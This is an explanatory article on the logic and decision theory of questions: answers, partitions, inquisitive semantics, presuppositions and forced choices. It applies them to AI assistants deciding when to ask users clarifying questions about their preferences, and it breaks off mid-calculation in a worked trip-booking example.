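# Formal theories of questioning and AI systems that ask people about their preferences

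## The problem of asking someone what they want

Formal theories of questioning use logic and probability to work out what a question is, which replies answer it, and whether it is worth asking. Philosophers, linguists and statisticians built these theories for their own purposes, but they now also have a practical use in AI assistants, which are programs that carry out requests people make in ordinary language. An assistant often has to find out what a person wants before it can carry out a request. The questions it asks the user to do this are called clarifying questions.

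Suppose someone tells an assistant to book a trip to another city on Friday, and a bus, a plane and a train all go there. The request doesn't specify whether the user would rather save money, time or carbon emissions. The assistant can guess or ask, and either choice can have drawbacks for the user.

### What guessing costs

Nobody states everything they want. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a request which fixed every detail of a picture might have to be as large as the picture. Most omissions are harmless, but an omission causes problems when the missing detail matters for the person's purpose. In an image of a family at breakfast, the wood of the table is a trivial detail unless the image is for a furniture catalog.

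Some wishes are also harder to discover than others. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, separates a person's immediate desires (what the person is asking for) from final goals (why the person is asking) and from background standards, such as a programmer's wish to stay in the same programming language. A person might not mention a background standard even when asked to explain the final goal. So someone can answer a general question like "What are you trying to achieve?" honestly and completely, yet leave out a standard that would spoil the result if it were broken.

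One study provides some evidence of how often first requests fall short. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers using a deep research agent, a program that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They compared the first and last versions of 203 queries that the participants had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of the pairs, the last version contained information missing from the first, and a third of those 176 first versions lacked preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison or the format of the answer. Three people is a tiny sample. The study also compared only queries that someone had reworded, so the share among requests in general is presumably lower.

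The same team then removed information from benchmark queries and observed how three agents responded. The agents mostly carried on with no sign of having noticed. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and answered anyway. Answers got substantially worse when the team removed the scope of the question or blurred its technical terms. Removing only preferences usually made a smaller difference, often too small to be statistically significant.

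Other experiments show the same readiness to guess. For *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), researchers took ordinary questions and deleted the thing each question was about. Five language models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of these prompts and answered the rest. In 469 cases, a model answered both the full and the cut version. It was right on the full version and wrong on the cut one in 97 of these cases, and the reverse was true in 20. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) suggests that models can recognize an ambiguous query when asked to analyze it, but rarely ask a clarifying question when asked to answer it.

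An assistant that acts on a wrong guess can do more damage than one that only gives a wrong answer, and the damage can be hard to spot. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured how agents perform when a task description omits its constraints or states them ambiguously. Task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. Those runs would look successful to a user who checked only whether the task was done. Some mistakes also cannot be undone. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance for its models gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025).

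### What asking costs

An assistant that asks every time makes people read its questions, think about them and type replies. The model in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) explicitly counts this effort, along with the harm of receiving the wrong action. The paper also points out that users can sometimes correct a mistake afterwards, which earlier work on clarification had mostly ignored. If an assistant drafts an email in the wrong tone, the user can fix it with a five-word complaint, and a question beforehand would have saved nothing. A mistake in buying a non-refundable plane ticket is much harder to correct, so there is more reason to ask first.

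Developers worry that AI systems will ask too few questions or too many. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but they list asking more clarifying questions than necessary on simple tasks among the habits that make it annoying and less useful.

How much a user benefits from answering questions depends heavily on the questions. Pranav M R and colleagues hid details from image descriptions and let a small language model question a simulated user, a second model that knew the full description. Without asking questions, the model recovered 14.8% of the hidden details. When it asked one question per hidden detail, up to fifteen in total, it still recovered only 27.7%. After training on which questions were useful, it recovered 78.2% with the same number of questions. The researchers then tested the trained and untrained versions with 76 people who had to reproduce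 a reference image. The trained version helped them get closer to the image with fewer questions and in less time.

Asking questions also has a less obvious drawback, which appears when people review the recommendation that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. The researchers made two of every three recommendations violate a stated requirement, for example by suggesting a lock with a two-week delivery time when it had to be installed within a week. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% for the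 others, and 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%.

Part of that extra acceptance is probably deserved. Responses that followed questions matched what the person had just said, while the other group's responses were based on preferences picked at random, which gave that group more to object to. Acceptance of correct responses rose by about as much as acceptance of faulty ones. The share of faulty responses in which people named the planted fault fell only from 38% to 30%, which could be chance. But a difference within the questioned group is harder to dismiss. People accepted 60% of the responses whose fault lay in a part of the decision they had been asked about, and 43% of those whose fault lay elsewhere, although both kinds were consistent with their answers. Discussing a topic with the assistant seems to have made people less watchful about that topic.

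### Worlds, propositions and expected utility

Comparing guessing with asking precisely requires a few ideas from logic and decision theory. A possible world is one way things could be, with every detail settled. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and logicians commonly identify it with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On this view, the proposition that the user cares most about price is the set of worlds in which the user cares most about price. One proposition entails another if every world in the first is also in the second. "The user cares most about price" entails "the user has a priority", but the second does not entail the first, because in some worlds the user's priority is speed.

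A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely a proposition is, here in the light of what the assistant knows. The probabilities of a set of propositions add up to 1 if exactly one of them must be true. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, with each one weighted by its probability:

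$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is an action and $s$ runs over the situations the user might be in.

An assistant cannot list complete worlds and does not need to. When booking a trip, it can treat two worlds that differ only in the color of the user's shoes as the same. It only needs to distinguish preference states, each of which is one hypothesis about what the user wants. A decision problem consists of a set of actions, a probability for each preference state, and a utility for each action in each state.

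### Where the two traditions come from

According to *Semantics of Questions* (Wiśniewski, 2015), logicians first applied modern formal tools to questions in the 1920s but made substantial progress only from the 1960s on. In a short note published in Polish in 1926, Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz treated "Who likes Mary?" as a sentence with a gap ("x likes Mary") plus an operator that fixes what may fill the gap. The logic of questions is also called erotetic logic, from the Greek word for a question.

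In 1939 the philosopher R. G. Collingwood wanted to replace the logic of propositions with a logic of question and answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* recounts that most later writers instead kept propositions as the basic material and explained questions in terms of the propositions that answer them. In Charles Hamblin's 1973 version, which is the simplest, a question sets up a choice among propositions, and its meaning is the set of its possible answers. In a 1976 book, Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel defined a direct answer as one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question", and a presupposition as a statement that must be true for the question to have a true answer.

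Jaakko Hintikka's analysis, also from 1976, starts from the person asking. On this analysis, a question is the request "Bring it about that I know ...", so the logic of knowledge determines which replies will satisfy the questioner. He later developed this into an account of inquiry as a game. Wiśniewski's own work deals with where questions come from. Someone who learns that either John or Helen likes Mary can sensibly ask whether John does. This step closely resembles drawing a conclusion from a premise, although the conclusion is a question. Wiśniewski's inferential erotetic logic specifies when such steps are valid.

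The other tradition began with experiments. Like the booking assistant, a scientist who can run a test before making a decision has to judge whether the result is worth the effort or expense. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues trace the two standard ways of scoring a test, or a question, to this literature. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley measured an experiment by how much it can be expected to reduce uncertainty. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961, and Ronald Howard in 1966, measured information by how much it can be expected to improve a decision. The two scores can differ because an answer may remove a lot of uncertainty without affecting what anyone should do.

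Hamblin's set of possible answers has no probabilities or utilities attached, so it gives no reason to prefer one well-formed question to another. A calculation like Raiffa and Schlaifer's does give a reason, but it starts from a list of possible results that someone has already drawn up, and it does not show whether that list is wrong.

### Booking the trip

We can now write the trip example from the beginning as a decision problem with four preference states. The user's priority is price with probability 0.4, speed with probability 0.3, low carbon emissions with probability 0.2, and nothing in particular with probability 0.1. The table gives the utility of each booking in each state, on a scale where 10 is best.

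| Booking | Price (0.4) | Speed (0.3) | Low carbon (0.2) | Nothing in particular (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Plane | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Train | 5 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 6.3 |

The last column follows from the formula:

- Bus: 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.2
- Plane: 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.8
- Train: 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.3

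If the assistant has to book without asking, it should book the train, even though the user's most likely priority is price and the bus is twice as good for a user who cares about price. An assistant that acted on the most likely preference would book the bus and do worse on average, because the bus is useless to a user in a hurry, while the train never scores below 5. If the other three states keep their relative proportions, the probability that price is the priority has to rise from 0.4 to about 0.51 before the bus overtakes the train.

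The train is still a compromise. There is a 0.7 probability that the user's priority is price or speed, and in either case another booking would score 10 while the train scores 5 or 6. Asking is useful because the user's answer could identify that better booking.

Suppose the assistant asks "What matters most to you on this trip?" The user might say "price", "well, I'm not in a hurry", or "nothing, really". The first reply settles the question and the second only narrows it down, so the assistant needs an account of what counts as an answer. The third rejects the question's assumption that something matters to the user, so the assistant also needs an account of when a question is well posed. It could have asked "Are you in a hurry?" or "Would you rather take the bus or the train?" instead, and it needs a way to decide which question to ask. After any reply, it must choose again between booking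 now and asking something more, so it also has to know when to stop asking.

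## What counts as an answer

In the trip example, the reply "price" settled the assistant's question, while "well, I'm not in a hurry" only narrowed down the possible answers. Logicians have proposed several definitions of an answer that explain this difference. The definitions give the same results in simple cases but not for everyday questions such as "What would be fine for dinner?"

A smaller example makes them easier to compare. An assistant is ordering dinner from a menu with two dishes, curry and noodles. The user might like both, only the curry, only the noodles, or neither, and tonight would be happy with any dish they like.

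### Lists of possible answers

Hamblin's set of possible answers to "Which dishes do you like?" contains "the user likes the curry" and "the user likes the noodles", whether or not they are true. Lauri Karttunen's 1977 version keeps only the true answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this difference as inessential. It raises a bigger problem with both versions: neither specifies what makes something a possible answer. Asked who is coming to dinner, someone might say "Paul is coming" or "Only Paul and Nina are coming". Hamblin's set includes the first reply but not the second, and it isn't clear why.

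Belnap and Steel, who wanted direct answers to give exactly the information a question calls for, divided a question into two parts. As Wiśniewski explains, the subject supplies the alternatives, and the request specifies how many of them an answer should include and whether the list must be complete. With the curry and the noodles as alternatives, different requests produce different direct answers:

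- One example: "I like the curry" or "I like the noodles".
- One or more examples: the same two answers, plus "I like the curry and the noodles".
- A complete list: "I like the curry and nothing else here", "I like the noodles and nothing else here", or "I like the curry, the noodles and nothing else here".

"Which dishes do you like?" can express any of these requests, so its wording alone doesn't determine which answers are direct. "Only the curry" is a direct answer to a request for a complete list, but it contains more information than needed to answer a request for one example.

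### Partitions

Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof's 1984 theory is built around the complete list. They argued that a question has exactly one complete true answer in each possible world. Worlds with the same complete answer can then go into the same group, and the groups form a partition: a division of all possibilities into exclusive cells. Van Rooij, in *Comparing Questions and Answers*, gives a general definition of a cell, which for the dinner question becomes

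$$\text{cell}(w) = \{v \in W : L(v) = L(w)\}$$

Here $W$ is the set of all worlds and $L(w)$ is the set of dishes the user likes in world $w$. The cell containing $w$ consists of every world in which the user likes exactly the same dishes as in $w$. This gives four cells: the user likes both dishes, only the curry, only the noodles, or neither.

On this theory, a direct answer is one of the cells, such as "only the curry". A complete answer is any consistent reply inside a single cell. "Only the curry, and my brother is a dentist" is complete but not direct, because it adds information nobody asked for. A partial answer rules out at least one cell and leaves more than one open. "I like the curry" is partial if the user might like the noodles as well.

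A reply is about a question if every cell lies either wholly inside the reply or wholly outside it. "I like the curry" meets this condition. Adding that the brother is a dentist violates it, because he is one in some worlds of a cell and not in others.

Groenendijk and Stokhof also ranked replies. One reply is better than another if it leaves open only some of the cells the other leaves open. If both leave the same cells open, the one with less extra information is better. So "I like the curry" is better than both "I like at least one of them" and the version with the dentist.

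Many pairs of replies can't be ranked this way. "If I don't like the noodles, I don't like the curry either" rules out a single cell, "only the curry". Van Rooij calls a conditional of this form a weaker answer than the counterpart of "I like the curry", which rules out two cells. But the definition doesn't support that ranking, because the conditional rules out "only the curry" and "I like the curry" leaves it open.

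Partitions also make it possible to compare questions. One question $Q$ entails another question $Q'$ if every cell of $Q$ lies inside a cell of $Q'$:

$$Q \models Q' \iff \text{for every } q \in Q \text{ there is a } q' \in Q' \text{ such that } q \subseteq q'$$

A question $Q$ entails a question $Q'$ when any complete answer to $Q$ also answers $Q'$. If one of two dishes is a curry, "Which of the two dishes do you like?" entails "Do you like the curry?", so an assistant with a complete answer to the first question has no reason to ask the second.

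Van Rooij explains why the definition has to cover every cell, not just the one containing the actual world. If a user likes both dishes, answering "yes" to "Do you like both dishes?" also reveals that they like the curry. But a user who likes only the curry would answer "no", which wouldn't tell the assistant whether they like the curry. The question about both dishes therefore doesn't entail the question about the curry.

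### Asking for every dish or for one

A partition works well for "Which dishes do you like?" if the assistant is building a lasting profile of the user's tastes. The question then has an exhaustive reading, so an answer has to cover every dish. "What would be fine tonight?" usually has another reading, on which one suitable dish is enough.

The handbook chapter *Questions* (Groenendijk and Stokhof, 2011) illustrates the two readings with "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" A tourist who asks this needs one shop, while someone setting up a distribution network for foreign newspapers needs all of them. The right reading depends on what the person asking has to decide.

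Groenendijk and Stokhof give a reason to doubt that the tourist is simply satisfied with a partial answer to the exhaustive question. "Not at the Bijenkorf" (a department store) is also a partial answer, because it rules out every list that includes the Bijenkorf, but it doesn't tell the tourist where to go. The tourist's question therefore seems to need its own set of answers.

An assistant can confuse the two readings in either direction. Suppose it asks what would be fine tonight and the user says "the curry". If the assistant treats this as a complete list, it will conclude that the user dislikes the noodles. It might then cancel dinner when the curry sells out, or stop suggesting noodles for months. If the assistant is instead planning a week of meals and asks which dishes the user likes, stopping at the first dish mentioned would mean curry every night. An assistant can also waste people's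 time by asking about forty dishes when it needs only one suitable dish.

On the exhaustive reading, the assistant must know every dish the user likes and also know that the user likes no others. Suppose the menu also includes soup, and the user likes only the curry and the noodles. If the assistant believes the user likes all three, it doesn't know which dishes the user likes on this reading, even though it is right about the curry and the noodles.

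Listeners often assume an answer is complete even when the speaker doesn't say so, so the same sentence can convey different information after different questions. Groenendijk and Stokhof's example is "John invited Mary". In reply to "Whom did John invite?", it means that John invited only Mary. In reply to "Who invited Mary?", it means that only John did. An assistant that saves "likes the curry" to its memory should therefore save the question as well. Otherwise the note won't show whether the user was giving a complete list or one example.

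### Information that settles a question

Inquisitive semantics defines a question by the information that would settle it. In *Inquisitive Logic*, Ciardelli models an information state as the set of possible worlds that the available information leaves open. A state supports a question if its information settles the question, and the question's meaning is the set of all states that support it. If a state supports a question, so does every state that contains more information. Ciardelli calls the largest supporting states the question's alternatives, because they contain just enough information to settle it.

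For the exhaustive question "Which of the two dishes do you like?", the alternatives are the same four cells as before. "What would be fine tonight?" has only two alternatives:

- The curry would be fine, which covers "both" and "only the curry".
- The noodles would be fine, which covers "both" and "only the noodles".

These alternatives overlap, because a user who likes both dishes could truthfully give either answer. No partition can represent such a question. In a partition, information settles a question only if it lies inside one cell. Learning that the curry would be fine settles what to order, so "both" and "only the curry" would have to share a cell. For the same reason, so would "both" and "only the noodles". All three possibilities would then be in one cell, so learning that at least one of the dishes would be fine would also settle the question. But an assistant that knew only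 this still wouldn't know which dish to order.

Ciardelli's own examples of questions with overlapping answers include "What is a present that Alice would really like?" The table shows how a reply's status differs between the two dinner questions.

| Reply | Possibilities left open | "Which of the two do you like?" | "What would be fine tonight?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only the curry" | Only the curry | Direct answer | Complete, but says more than necessary |
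| "The curry, at least" | Both; only the curry | Partial answer | Direct answer |
| "At least one of them" | Both; only the curry; only the noodles | Partial answer | Not an answer |
| "Neither" | Neither | Direct answer | Corrective answer, which denies that anything would be fine |

Much as with partitions, one of these questions entails another if every alternative of the first lies inside an alternative of the second. If the user likes at least one dish, the exhaustive question entails the question about tonight, but not the other way round. Asking the exhaustive question would then always get the assistant what it needs for tonight, though the user might take much longer to answer it.

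Several questions can also jointly entail another question. In Ciardelli's example of rolling a die, knowing both whether the result is odd or even and whether it is low (1 or 2), middle (3 or 4) or high (5 or 6) is enough to identify the number, although neither fact is enough alone. An assistant could use the same test to check whether the answers to a planned series of questions are guaranteed to give it the information it needs.

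### "It depends"

Suppose the assistant asks "Do you want the curry or the noodles tonight?" and the user says "It depends whether I get home late." This doesn't rule out either dish, so it isn't even a partial answer. But it does show that the assistant's hypotheses are too simple. Instead of "wants the curry" and "wants the noodles", it needs hypotheses about what the user would want in each situation:

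- Curry either way.
- Noodles either way.
- Curry if late and noodles if early.
- Noodles if late and curry if early.

"It depends" rules out the first two. The assistant now has to find out which of the other two is right and when the user will get home.

Ciardelli's logic can express this kind of dependency as a conditional that links two questions, here "Will you be late?" and "Which dish do you want?" Each alternative of the conditional is one way the first answer could determine the second. With two situations and two dishes, there are $2^2 = 4$ alternatives, which are the four hypotheses above.

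The assistant might follow up with "If you get home late, which dish will you want?" The expected answers are "If I'm late, the curry" and "If I'm late, the noodles". In standard logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so both answers are true if the user isn't late. Because they overlap, they can't be cells of a partition.

The user might also say "I won't be late." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply makes the question pointless without resolving it as intended, and that a basic partition theory can't capture this special status. Inquisitive semantics does slightly better because, although it counts the reply as settling the question, it places the reply inside both alternatives at once, so the assistant can detect that the user hasn't chosen a dish.

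### "Probably not" and "the same as last time"

"Probably not" changes how likely the possibilities are without ruling any out, so it isn't a partial answer in either partition theory or inquisitive semantics. Ciardelli mentions that information states could contain probabilities, but the book's logic doesn't include them.

In the trip example, a reply that rules nothing out can still change what the assistant should choose. Suppose the assistant asks "Do you have any time to spare on Friday?" and the user says "Probably not." If this raises the probability that speed is the priority from 0.3 to 0.8, and the other three states keep their relative proportions, the expected utility of the plane becomes about 8.2, compared with 6.1 for the train and 1.5 for the bus. The assistant should then switch from the train to the plane.

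Other replies settle a question only for someone who already knows certain facts. Van Rooij's example is "What are the official languages of Belgium?", answered with "The official languages of its major neighboring countries." On its own, this reply doesn't even partially answer the question. But it does answer it for someone who knows that those neighbors are France, Germany and the Netherlands and knows which languages are official there.

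Van Rooij handles such replies by adding the questioner's knowledge, represented by the set $K$ of worlds the questioner considers possible. A reply $A$ then settles the question for that questioner if the worlds in both $K$ and $A$ all lie inside one cell:

$$K \cap A \subseteq q \quad \text{for some cell } q$$

"The same as last time" tells an assistant with access to the order history exactly what to buy, but it doesn't help one without that access. The user may not know which kind of assistant they are talking to. Hintikka's definition of a conclusive answer also takes the questioner's knowledge into account. An assistant shouldn't ask a question if all of $K$ already lies inside one cell, because it then knows the answer.

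### Which theory suits preference questions

Theorists mainly disagree about whether a question can have several complete true answers. Belnap called the assumption that it has only one the "Unique Answer Fallacy". Groenendijk and Stokhof reply that some apparent counterexamples are really two questions. For example, someone who asks "Where is your father? Or where is your mother?" is inviting the listener to choose which question to answer. They also point out that the theory Belnap developed with Michael Bennett, which allows several complete answers, has trouble with questions joined by "and" and loses some of the entailments that hold when questions are treated as partitions. But they accept that the tourist's question seems to have a reading of its own, and they suggest that questions may not all have the same kind of meaning.

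Ciardelli makes a different complaint, that Hamblin's and Belnap's approaches interpret statements directly but questions only through their answers. Belnap and Steel thought it pointless to build a system of deduction with questions as premises and conclusions, but Ciardelli built one that uses a single definition of entailment for statements and questions. In *Asking and Answering* (Cordes, 2021), Dorota Leszczyńska-Jasion comments on a chapter by Ciardelli and says the argument for replacing the notion of an answer with that of a resolution is inconclusive.

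Basic inquisitive semantics also does not capture some differences in wording that an assistant needs to recognize. The same information settles "Is the door open?" and "Is the door open or closed?", but "yes" is a sensible reply only to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes extensions of the theory that capture such differences.

Inquisitive semantics is the best fit for preference questions whose acceptable answers overlap. Belnap and Steel's request for one example also produces the right direct answers to "What would be fine tonight?", but inquisitive semantics can also test whether any other information, such as a past order, settles the question, and it shows which other questions have answers that would settle it.

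The assistant still needs a partition to calculate probabilities. Suppose the probability is 0.3 that the user likes both dishes, 0.3 that they like only the curry, 0.3 that they like only the noodles, and 0.1 that they like neither. The curry then has a 0.6 probability of being fine, and so do the noodles. These add up to 1.2 because both include the case where the user likes both dishes. The assistant should therefore assign probabilities to the four exclusive cells and use the overlapping alternatives to decide when it knows enough to order. To predict the reply, it also needs to estimate how often someone who likes both dishes will say "the curry", which none of these theories provides.

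## Presuppositions and badly posed questions about preferences

A question may have no true answer, even when the assistant knows exactly which replies would answer it. For example, "What matters most to you on this trip?" presupposes that something matters most to the user. A user with no top priority can object, but may instead say "price" just to be helpful, and the assistant can't tell that false answer from a sincere one.

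### What a question takes for granted

Belnap and Steel define a presupposition of a question as whatever must be true for the question to have a true answer. Wiśniewski (2001), in *Questions and Inferences*, defines it as a statement that every direct answer entails. For example, "the user's priority is price", "the user's priority is speed" and "the user's priority is low carbon emissions" each entail that the user has a priority, so a question with these three direct answers presupposes that the user has one.

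Both definitions pick out the same statements, because every direct answer entails a statement exactly when no direct answer can be true unless the statement is. Wiśniewski's version is easier to apply because an assistant with a list of answers can check them one at a time.

A corrective answer denies a question's presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?", to which someone might reply that Jones lives in none of them. Most theorists don't count this reply as a direct answer. But the same words can also form a yes-no question, and "no" is then a direct answer. "Do you care about price, speed or carbon?" has the same two readings. In speech, intonation usually shows which one is meant, but a typed question has no intonation, so a user may think they have to pick one of the three.

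### Sound questions

A question is sound if at least one of its direct answers is true. One false presupposition makes a question unsound, but finding that a few of its presuppositions are true doesn't establish that it is sound. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user's priority is price, speed or carbon, and the user cares only about comfort. The presupposition that the user has a priority is true, but all three direct answers are false.

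The statement to check is "the user's priority is price, speed or carbon". Every direct answer entails it, and if it is true, one of the direct answers must be true. Wiśniewski calls a presupposition with this second property prospective. Any question with a finite list of direct answers has a prospective presupposition, formed by joining the answers with "or". An assistant that shows the user a row of buttons therefore has only one statement to check.

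Some questions have infinitely many direct answers, and these can be unsound even when all their presuppositions are true. In one of Wiśniewski's formal languages, a direct answer to "Which x is P?" replaces x with a name. Suppose the language has infinitely many names and the question is "Which dish reminds you of home?" The only dish that does is a stew the user's grandmother invented, and it has no name. Every direct answer is then false, but a short proof shows that every presupposition is true:

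1. Take any presupposition $A$. It is a finite sentence, so it contains finitely many names, and some name $c$ doesn't occur in it.
2. "$c$ reminds the user of home" is a direct answer, so it entails $A$. Because $A$ doesn't mention $c$, the entailment can't depend on what $c$ stands for. So "something reminds the user of home" also entails $A$.
3. Something does remind the user of home, namely the stew. So $A$ is true.

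If there were finitely many names, the sentence that joins all the answers with "or" would be a false presupposition. No finite sentence can join all the answers when there are infinitely many names.

Wiśniewski calls a question normal if its presuppositions together guarantee a true direct answer:

$$\text{Pres}(Q) \Vdash dQ$$

Here $\text{Pres}(Q)$ is the set of presuppositions, $dQ$ is the set of direct answers, and $\Vdash$ means that if everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. The question about the dish isn't normal. It becomes normal if the semantics allows only situations in which everything has a name, so normality depends on the semantics as well as on the question.

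A shopping assistant can easily wrongly assume that its catalog includes what the user wants. Even if the assistant is certain that the user wants a lamp, the question "Which of these six lamps do you want?" may have no true answer, because the right lamp may not be among the six.

### Three ways to have no preference

"Which do you prefer, A or B?" has two direct answers, and its prospective presupposition is that the user strictly prefers one option to the other. This presupposition can fail in at least three ways.

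The user may be indifferent, judging the two options equally good. Or the user may find them incomparable, neither ranking one above the other nor regarding them as equal. This can happen if the bus is cheaper, the train is more comfortable, and the user has no fixed rate for trading money against comfort. Philosophers often distinguish the two cases by making one option slightly better. If the bus fare drops by one euro, an indifferent user should prefer the bus, but a user who finds the options incomparable may still be unable to rank them.

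The user may also have no settled view yet. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, an interview study from 2025, asked people which patient should receive a kidney. While reasoning about the choice, four participants changed their minds about whether some feature of the patients mattered, two of them when the interviewer asked why they had counted or ignored a patient's dependents. Four others said they needed more information, which might change their initial judgment. Interviews like these show people forming a view while they answer, though they can't establish how common unsettled views are.

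A user can also have a preference without being able to identify it. The question is then sound, but the user can't answer it. In the other cases, the question's options omit a true reply, and each such reply calls for a different next step.

| User's situation | True reply | What the assistant can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | "Either is fine" | Choose one |
| Finds them incomparable | "I can't rank them" | Ask about the conflicting considerations, or leave the choice to the user |
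| No settled view | "I don't know yet" | Offer information or more time |

### What forced choices hide

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between two responses. If the interface accepts only "A" or "B", every user has to pick one. Their choices may split evenly, which an analyst would normally take to mean that the two responses are equally valuable. The same split would appear if half the users strongly preferred A and half strongly preferred B.

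*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a forced choice can also make a sensible person look irrational. A user may be unable to rank the bus against the train but prefer a cheaper bus ticket to a more expensive one. If the interface requires a choice, this user might pick the bus over the train one day and the train over a slightly cheaper bus the next. The recorded preferences are then circular: cheaper bus over bus, bus over train, train over cheaper bus. No assignment of utilities fits all three. If the user could have answered "I can't rank them", the record would contain only the preference for the cheaper bus, with no contradiction.

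*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behavior alone can't reveal which explanation is correct when a choice is hard. It accepts that a model with enough good data could learn to reproduce people's responses to hard choices, which might be enough to predict what someone will click. But an assistant that acts for the user needs to know more, because an indifferent user will be happy to let it choose, while someone facing a hard choice may want to make it themselves.

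In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people don't have to choose. Participants read about pairs of hypothetical patients and were asked who should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to name a patient in each of 15 questions. A second group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

If people flip a coin only when they see the patients as equal, it should be safe to drop the coin flips, or to count each one as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduced the forced choices:

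| Way of counting | Votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83% |
| Coin flips allowed, then dropped | 89% |
| Coin flips allowed, then split in half | 77% |

McElfresh and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant. Their test counted each vote separately, although each person cast fifteen, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the test indicates.

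The figures also give a rough idea of what people do when they can't flip a coin. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and people with a firm preference voted the same way in both, about 71% of those who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient. So a forced choice partly reflects weak leanings that people would rather not act on.

Forced answers probably should not count as preferences. In one comparison, two patients who needed a kidney were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly favored the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin did so. A system trained on the forced answers would learn to deny people kidneys over one drink a week, although most people apparently don't want that difference to decide who gets one.

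Coin flips don't have a single meaning either. In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The best fit for 29 of them was that they flipped when the patients seemed nearly equal, and for 22 that they flipped when both patients seemed deserving. A neural network, which doesn't explain the flips, fit best for 30. The explanation closest to incomparability, that people flip unless one patient is better in every respect, was the best fit for nobody. This counts against a simple version of incomparability, but being better in every respect is a demanding standard, and the researchers had only 20 answers per person.

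More recent evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Besides choosing an answer, voters can declare a tie or say both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.8 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% and "both are bad" made up 17.0%, so voters chose neither answer more than a third of the time.

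The extra buttons showed that people had become harder to satisfy, which a forced choice would probably have hidden. When Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs of models that hadn't changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among voters who did pick an answer, the stronger model won about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start, so people hadn't changed their minds about which model was better.

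Arena's buttons mix the question of which answer is better with the question of whether either is good enough. Someone who thinks one answer is poor and the other is terrible has a strict preference, but will probably press "both are bad", which doesn't record it. Asking the two questions separately would record both the preference and the judgment that neither answer is good enough.

Rating systems normally treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets in which ties made up 30–40% of the comparisons, and found that ignoring ties when updating ratings made predictions of later results 1–3% more accurate. Ties were also more common for very easy queries and for highly objective ones. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris,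 so the tie reflects the query more than the models. This is a reason to record ties separately from wins, since an analyst who has only forced choices can't decide how to treat ties.

Replies of "I can't compare these" often get even less attention. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) allows an expert to answer that two alternatives are incomparable, but notes that practical methods for learning from preferences discard such cases. The discarded cases are likely to be those where people's goals conflict, which is when an assistant most needs guidance.

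A tie button corrects a false presupposition, but even a complete set of replies doesn't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose model X fixes a serious factual error on one prompt and model Y has slightly better style on another. Each model wins one comparison, and the record would look the same if the error were trivial and the difference in style enormous. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm using only such comparisons can systematically find the model people would most prefer. Finding that model also requires ratings of how good the responses are.

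### The cost of a missing answer

The trip example shows what can be lost when a question leaves out an answer. Its four preference states were price (probability 0.4), speed (0.3), low carbon (0.2) and no priority (0.1). The assistant could offer all four as answers or only the first three.

If it offers all four and the user answers truthfully, the assistant can book the best option in every case. That is the bus for price, the plane for speed and the train for low carbon, each with a utility of 10. For a user with no priority it is the train, with a utility of 5. The expected utility after asking is

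$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 5 = 9.5$$

Now suppose the assistant asks only "Is your priority price, speed or carbon?", and a user with no priority says "price". The assistant books the bus, which has a utility of 0 for this user:

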